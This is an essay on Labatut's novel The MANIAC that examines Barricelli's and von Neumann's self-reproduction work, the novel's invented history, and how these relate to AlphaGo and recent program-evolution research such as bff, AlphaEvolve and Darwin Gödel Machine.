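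The scheme also allows for evolution. If the description covers an extra device F as well as D, every descendant makes F too. Dyson quotes von Neumann comparing such machines to genes, which both reproduce and cause the production of "certain specific enzymes". If the part of the description that covers F changes by accident, later generations inherit the altered F. A change in the part that covers D will usually leave the offspring unable to reproduce. Living cells use DNA in the same two ways, as instructions for making proteins and as something to copy, and von Neumann worked this out before anyone knew the structure of DNA. Brenner explains this contribution in the novel.

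Barricelli started from random numbers and waited for an organism to form instead of designing one. His norms copied single numbers, and the reproduction of whole groups emerged without a plan. These groups had no coded description and no constructor to read one, because the norms copied their genes directly.

Von Neumann's theory explains how something as complicated as a cell can reproduce, but a designer has to supply the first machine and its description. Barricelli experimented to explore how reproducing groups could arise without a designer, though the organisms that appeared in his Princeton experiments could not build anything.

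This makes theft unlikely, and so does the chronology. Von Neumann gave his lecture five years before Barricelli reached Princeton. In 1951, before he could have talked to von Neumann there, Barricelli was asking for time on a large computer to study early evolution. He could have read the lecture, which appeared in print that year, but his experiments do not use its main idea. The two men may still have influenced each other in small ways, if they talked at all.

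Even if something like Barricelli's random row of cells turns up in von Neumann's papers, it isn't a sign that von Neumann copied him. In February 1949, four years before Barricelli's experiments, Ulam wrote to von Neumann about an infinite line on which each whole-number point has an even chance of holding a particle. Dyson quotes the letter. Ulam was wondering how a one-dimensional universe might develop, so his interest was in cosmology, not reproduction, but his model also started from a random line.

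The real dispute over credit involving von Neumann concerned the computer. In a remark Dyson quotes, Willis Ware, one of the engineers, recalled that von Neumann had been in the right place with the right connections and the right idea, setting aside the unresolved "hassle" over "whose ideas they really were". J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, who built the earlier computer ENIAC, resented the credit von Neumann received for the idea of storing programs in memory. Labatut may have based Barricelli's grievance on theirs.

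The real Barricelli does have reason to complain about credit, though more from later writers than from von Neumann. The New York Review of Books, in its review of the novel, mentions "the artificial life simulations run by von Neumann", but Barricelli ran them. Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton remained a design on paper during his lifetime.

### The dispute over invented history

Labatut explained his methods to Dahn (2022) in *Author Q&A*, a *Physics Today* interview about his previous book, *When We Cease to Understand the World*. In scientific papers, he looks for the line or two at the beginning or end where the author lets something personal slip. The magazine Lampoon quotes him describing his research as "mostly reading and underlining". He told Dahn that he first wrote all of the earlier book as nonfiction and found that it wasn't enough. "You have to be willing to pervert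 and distort your raw materials," he said, because the aim of fiction is a different kind of truth.

Labatut's best example is Werner Heisenberg's night on the island of Heligoland in 1925, when the physicist arrived at his version of quantum mechanics. Heisenberg left an account of it, but Labatut argues that nobody can get inside that night without fiction. In Louisiana Channel's *Fiction Gives Reality a Human Shape*, he calls fiction a tool for making sense of what reality presents to us. The argument works well for Barricelli, who was probably ignored. There is too little evidence for a historian to describe how he felt about it, but a novelist can imagine a man who believes he has created a new kind of evolution and sees the world credit someone else. Labatut also labels the book as fiction and lists his sources, so he can fairly say that he has not tricked anyone.

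Some reviewers accept this entirely. Nautilus' *The Creeping Techno-Horror of “The MANIAC”* (2023) quotes the novel's Feynman on atomic bombs that seemed to have "a will of their own", reports finding no evidence that the real Feynman said it, and argues that whether he did is not what matters. The Millions defends Labatut by citing the German writer W. G. Sebald, who said that a writer adulterates the truth to reach a higher one.

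The historian Steingart (2024) makes the most serious case against Labatut in *Benjamin Labatut, The MANIAC*. She credits him with careful research and a gift for explaining difficult theories, and she objects to the kind of story he tells rather than to particular errors. Historians have spent decades showing that science is collaborative, but in his book the other characters are "sidekicks tasked with highlighting von Neumann's brilliance". She also objects to the stereotype of the mad mathematician, because she says mathematicians are no more prone to mental illness than doctors or plumbers.

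Steingart doesn't discuss Barricelli, but Barricelli illustrates both points. He started his own research programme before he met von Neumann and continued it after von Neumann died. In the novel, he matters mainly for his hatred of a greater man, and he has to begin by denying that he is mad.

The New York Review of Books instead argues that "speaking through the dead" in the form of testimony brings responsibilities. Its reviewer knew that Wigner's real memoir was much less poetic than Labatut's Wigner, and kept getting distracted trying to work out who had really said what.

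Others have mistaken Labatut's inventions for fact. Near the end of the novel, von Neumann writes in a letter that technology is part of us "just like the web is part of the spider." The Millions says these are not von Neumann's own words, and The American treats the letter as presumably fictional. But a review in Issues in Science and Technology, a science policy magazine, attributes the words to von Neumann's real 1955 essay "Can We Survive Technology?" and takes its title from them. The reviewer knew that the book mixed fact and fiction and had quoted Labatut saying so. The book's label didn't prevent the mistake because it doesn't tell readers which sentences are invented.

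Labatut has an answer to this as well. He told Publishers Weekly that, apart from the mystery at the centre of his books, "it's just history. You can find it somewhere else." Readers can do that for von Neumann, who has several biographies, but much less easily for Barricelli, and most people who read the monologue will never read anything else about him. Labatut also told Dahn that contradictions in scientists' lives are good material for fiction "because who can call you out on it?" He was talking about Erwin Schrödinger, whose life many people have studied, and far fewer people could correct Labatut about Barricelli.

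The accusation of theft probably misleads readers the least, because it comes from a bitter narrator whom they have reason to doubt. The withdrawal of the machine is more likely to mislead them because it sounds like a plain event. A reader who distrusts everything Barricelli says about von Neumann's motives can still believe that von Neumann shut the experiments down.

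## How far the experiments anticipate later AI

### The link in the novel

In *The MANIAC*, von Neumann expects far more from self-reproducing machines than Barricelli achieved with his numbers. The Marginalian's *The Mind in the Machine* quotes a speech in which von Neumann says that complexity "is probably degenerative" at its lower levels, so a simple automaton can only produce simpler ones. Above a certain level the process could become "explosive", and each machine could produce others more capable than itself. This part of the speech follows the real von Neumann, who said much the same in lectures in 1948 and 1949.

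The character then goes well beyond the lectures. He says that if "my automata" could evolve freely in an ever-expanding digital cosmos, they would pass through the stages of biological evolution far faster than living things did, outnumber us, and perhaps one day rival our intelligence. After a slow start, they would "spawn and burst into our lives like so many hungry locusts".

The words "my automata" identify the speaker as von Neumann. The Marginalian doesn't name the narrator who reports the speech, but it is most likely Wigner, because he discusses the same machines in the passage that Rojo quotes. There he compares the world they might live in to Barricelli's, so Labatut explicitly links Barricelli to the automata at least once.

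In the speech, the automata would also advance by "crossbreeding and pollinating", but the machine that the real von Neumann designed reproduces alone, and its descendants change only through accidents to the coded description. Barricelli found that crossing produced most of the successful new varieties of his organisms. Labatut seems to have given von Neumann's machines a feature of those organisms. This is ironic, perhaps unintentionally, because in the novel Barricelli accuses von Neumann of stealing his ideas.

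Later, an unnamed questioner asks the dying von Neumann what a machine would need before it could think and act as people do. In a whisper, he answers that it would have to "grow, not be built", understand language, and play, "like a child". Labatut apparently invented the exchange. In Dyson's history, near the end of his life, von Neumann has his daughter test him on sums as simple as seven plus four, until she can't bear it and leaves the room.

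From there the novel jumps to AlphaGo. Booktrek's *The master of Go* (2025) shows that Labatut assembled this part from match commentaries, scientific papers and above all the 2017 documentary *AlphaGo*. The passages that reviewers quote from it don't mention Barricelli, and reviewers generally treat the program as von Neumann's descendant. Simon (2023), in *Nightmares of Reason*, calls it "just one of Johnny's AI children", and Western Sydney University's *Nuclear bombs, AI and the madness of reason* says Labatut seems to present today's algorithms as von Neumann's offspring. Readers therefore have to connect Barricelli's numbers to AlphaGo themselves.

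### The case for Barricelli

The best testimony for linking Barricelli's experiments to later AI comes from Julian Bigelow, the engineer who built the IAS machine. In *Turing's Cathedral*, Dyson reports that Bigelow thought only Barricelli, at the time, "really understood the path toward genuine artificial intelligence." Dyson explains that Barricelli was using computers to study evolution and also using evolution to improve what computers could do.

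Bigelow's "only" is too strong, though his opinion deserves some weight because he knew the machine and many of the people who used it. In 1948 Alan Turing had described an "unorganized machine". The Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas explains it in *Is Life a Form of Computation?* as a randomly connected neural network modelled on an infant's brain. In 1950 Turing proposed making a machine like a child's mind and then educating it, and he compared the search for a good child machine to evolution. The deathbed remark in the novel is closer to Turing's proposal than to anything Barricelli wrote.

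Barricelli did have a theory of intelligence. He denied that evolution was blind trial and error. In a passage Dyson quotes, he argues that the rules of heredity organize the genes of a whole species into "a collective intelligence mechanism" for solving new problems quickly. He expected people to object that an unfit animal needs no intelligence to die. He replied in 1963 that a single neuron needs none to do its job either, and nobody concludes from this that the brain is unintelligent.

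This is a good reply to the objection, but it shows only that unintelligent parts can make up an intelligent whole, not that a species is such a whole. Barricelli based that claim on a broad definition of intelligence as mainly the ability to solve problems. Evolution and AlphaGo are both intelligent by that definition, but that doesn't mean they work in the same way.

Dyson argues instead that Barricelli's organisms have already spread as ordinary software. Programmers combined machine instructions into subroutines, subroutines into languages, and all of these into operating systems such as MS-DOS and UNIX, which Dyson calls "complex numerical symbioorganisms". Successful code led people to build more computers to run it. It spread first on floppy disks and then through networks, and Dyson describes its users as "symbiotic hosts".

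Dyson acknowledges that people write and copy software, which is a difficulty for comparing it with living things. He answers that we should compare a program with DNA rather than with an organism. DNA also needs a cell to copy it, so a program's dependence on a host makes the analogy stronger.

That accounts for how software is copied, but not how it is written. By Dyson's figures, IBM's operating system OS/360 took five thousand programmer-years to write and debug. Barricelli wanted entities that could change only by mutation and selection, so that nobody could credit their improvement to anything else. Software doesn't meet that condition, because programmers deliberately work to improve it. Dyson's comparison is a useful way to think about why some code spreads, but it isn't evidence that Barricelli's process produced the code.

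### Influence

Barricelli had very little influence on artificial life, and there is no sign that he influenced AlphaGo. Mark Bedau told Nautilus in 2014 that he had not heard of Barricelli, and that he probably knew more of the field's history than most people in it. In 2020, *From Idea to Reality* described Barricelli as still relatively unknown among artificial life researchers, although he could justifiably count as one of the field's founders.

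The exception is Alvy Ray Smith, a co-founder of the animation studio Pixar. As a doctoral student, Smith came across Barricelli's printed images while researching the history of cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all change by the same local rule. He was astonished that anyone had made pictures with such crude computers. He told Nautilus that Barricelli "got me thinking about computer animation before I thought about computer animation."

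Smith also said that he had never thought about it that way before, so he made the connection in hindsight, and it concerns pictures, not learning or intelligence. Nautilus also notes, correctly, that Barricelli's worlds resemble the one-dimensional cellular automata that Stephen Wolfram later championed. But people can arrive at similar ideas independently, and this seems to have happened often with Barricelli's.

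### How AlphaGo learned

AlphaGo's method was also different. The program used neural networks, which are large formulas with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. DeepMind, the Google company that made it, trained the program in stages:

1. A "policy network" took a Go position and gave a probability for each possible move. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from human games, adjusting the weights so that it predicted the human player's move more often.
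2. The network then played against earlier versions of itself, and further adjustments made the moves that led to wins more likely.
3. DeepMind used games of self-play to train a "value network", which estimated from a position who would win.

During a match, AlphaGo combined the networks with a tree search, which explores possible moves, replies to them, replies to those, and so on. There are far too many to explore them all. At each point the search followed the move with the highest score, which was roughly

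Q + cP / (1 + N)

Here Q is how well the move has turned out in the search so far, P is the probability from the policy network, N is the number of times the search has already tried the move, and c is a constant. The search therefore started with moves to which the policy network gave a high probability, and gradually shifted to those that had turned out well.

The formula helps to explain the most dramatic scene in the last part of the novel. Lee won the fourth game with a wedge at move 78. AlphaGo then played several terrible moves; in Labatut's words, it "had become delusional". The policy network had given Lee's move a very small P, so the search had barely examined what might follow it. *The master of Go* points out that Labatut has Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, scream at the screen, which he hardly does in the documentary.

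DeepMind's software calculated how to change AlphaGo's weights, and DeepMind's staff decided what counted as success. The weights didn't reproduce or compete for space in memory, so AlphaGo is not an example of self-copying code evolving. In Barricelli's Princeton experiments, the only way to succeed was to be copied.

The closest thing to AlphaGo in Barricelli's work is the Tac-Tix experiment. But when one of his organisms lost a game, it failed to get a cell, and nothing in the result showed which of its numbers had caused the loss. In AlphaGo's training, every game produced a calculated correction to each weight. The corrections were often poor, but over millions of games together they improved its play. This is probably a large part of why AlphaGo became a champion while Barricelli's organisms stayed at beginner level.

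Falltide draws the same contrast, saying that modern AI came from connections between artificial neurons and not from "artificial organisms that would live, die and evolve". Its claim that these networks learn by brute force from randomized simulations is less reliable. That is closer to a description of the Monte Carlo method, which uses large numbers of random trials to estimate something too complicated to calculate. Stanislaw Ulam and von Neumann developed the method for nuclear weapons work. AlphaGo's tree search is distantly related to it, and judged positions in part by playing quick, partly random games to the end. The match in Seoul is therefore historically connected to von Neumann's circle, but through the bomb calculations rather than Barricelli's work.

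In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves and learned only by playing itself, without human games. It won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. Its successor AlphaZero, with which the novel ends, learned chess and the Japanese game shogi in the same way. These programs fit the remark about playing like a child much better than the original AlphaGo, which was first trained on games played by adults.

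### What "grown, not built" means

AI researchers now use a phrase very similar to the one Labatut gave to von Neumann. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, quotes his colleague Chris Olah as saying that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built." Olah means that developers set the conditions for training but do not design the mechanisms that form inside the network.

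In 1953 Barricelli chose the norms and the starting numbers, but he had to study the printouts to find out what they produced. He could not fully explain why some worlds flourished and others collapsed, even though he had written every rule. In this respect the experiments do anticipate an important feature of modern AI, that someone can write a short, fully known procedure and still not understand what it produces.

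The resemblance doesn't go much further. In Barricelli's worlds, growth meant patterns multiplied and took over territory. A neural network multiplies only if somebody copies its file. It usually keeps the same number of weights throughout training, and training changes how well it meets a target that people have chosen.

In 2020 Alexander Mordvintsev, a colleague of Agüera y Arcas, made a system that falls somewhere in between. He put a small neural network into every cell of a cellular automaton and trained it to grow a picture he had chosen. Agüera y Arcas recalls seeing one that grew a lizard and could regenerate its tail, limbs and even its head. This looks like the self-repair that Barricelli tested by deleting genes, but Barricelli's organisms restored patterns that nobody had chosen in advance.

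### Work closer to Barricelli's

In late 2023, Agüera y Arcas and several collaborators began an experiment that is much more like Barricelli's than AlphaGo is. He describes it in an essay for Nautilus. They filled a "soup" with thousands of tapes, each a string of 64 random bytes. The computer repeatedly picked two tapes, joined them end to end, and ran the result as a program in a very simple language called bff. The program could alter its own bytes as it ran. The computer then separated the two tapes and returned them to the soup.

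At first almost nothing happened, because only 7 of the 256 byte values were instructions. In one run, imperfect copiers began to compete after about two million interactions. After about 5.6 million, a program that could copy a whole tape suddenly appeared and spread, and the number of operations per interaction rose from a few to thousands.

Complex programs arose even when the experimenters turned random mutation off, as Barricelli's organisms had under norms that involved no chance. Agüera y Arcas concludes that short pieces of code which happened to produce more code had joined into larger units that did it better. He calls this symbiosis, an explanation Barricelli would have liked. Agüera y Arcas credits Lynn Margulis with the idea and discusses Turing and von Neumann at length in the essay, but never mentions Barricelli.

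The experiment also goes beyond Barricelli's in one important respect. His norms copied his numbers, so he had assumed the ability to reproduce from the start. In the soup no rule copies anything, and a program that copies through its own instructions has to form. The experiment therefore addresses von Neumann's problem as well as Barricelli's.

Agüera y Arcas suggests that life arises wherever there is computation, a source of noise and enough time. This is a broad claim to base on bff, where a few instructions in a loop are enough to make a copier. *Computational Life* (2024), the paper on which the essay is based, reports that self-copying programs are possible in one minimal language but had not appeared.

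Other researchers now evolve programs with language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a system that shows a language model some earlier programs, asks it for improvements, scores the results automatically and keeps the best for the next round. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969.

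Parts of this resemble Barricelli's experiments. The model sees several programs at once and can combine them, somewhat as crossing does. The system also keeps partly separate populations and lets them exchange members, as he did to stop one organism from taking over. But the programs do not reproduce, and the model's changes are informed guesses rather than accidents.

*Darwin Gödel Machine*, by Zhang and colleagues (2025), describes something closer to reproduction. Its coding agents produce offspring by rewriting their own code, and their best score on a standard test of software repairs rose from 20% to 50%. The language model that does the rewriting stayed the same, so each agent inherited its most complicated part unchanged.

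In both systems the test stays fixed, which was Galloway's objection to Tac-Tix. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having a language model write programs for Core War, a 1980s game in which programs fight for control of a shared memory. Each new program had to beat all the earlier ones, so the test changed as the programs did. Over many rounds the programs got better at beating human-written opponents they had not faced before. Of the three systems, this is the most like Barricelli's world of parasites and rivals, although here too the next generation is produced by the language model rather than by the programs themselves.

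### The novel as a warning

Labatut means the story to frighten people. In a passage quoted by Nautilus, he calls AI "a future that inspires hope and horror". By placing the Go match after the hydrogen bomb, he invites readers to expect another disaster. Issues in Science and Technology interprets the AlphaZero ending as a warning that machine intelligence keeps growing.

The Go match alone can't account for all of the novel's dread, since AlphaGo could only play Go. Readers in 2023 brought their knowledge of chatbots to it. The locusts in von Neumann's speech are a different danger from a program that defeats a champion. AlphaGo did what its makers wanted, better than anyone expected, while Barricelli's parasites spread because they were good at reproducing, and they ruined his experiment. The novel tends to blur these dangers, though either could arise without the other.

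Ecker (2025), in *Inhuman Intelligence*, objects that Labatut's fear comes too late. He doubts that the world serves human goals now, an assumption behind worries about "alignment", or keeping AI directed at human goals. He draws on Beverley Best's study of the third volume of Marx's *Capital*, *The Automatic Fetish*, which argues that capital organizes the everyday world without appearing there as itself. Capital in this sense is a relation between people that governs how they work and who gets the products. Ecker treats it as a kind of non-human intelligence, and says Labatut doesn't realize that we already live under one.

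Barricelli's remark about neurons supports Ecker's argument. If a species can solve problems that none of its members understands, perhaps a market can too, and the fact that everyone in the market is human would be no defence of it. But the argument has the same gap as before, because a system can have large and orderly effects without being intelligent. Ecker's point is stronger without calling the market intelligent. People already depend on a system that nobody controls and that often works against them, and companies within that system are building AI to make money, which gives Labatut's readers more reason to worry about AI.
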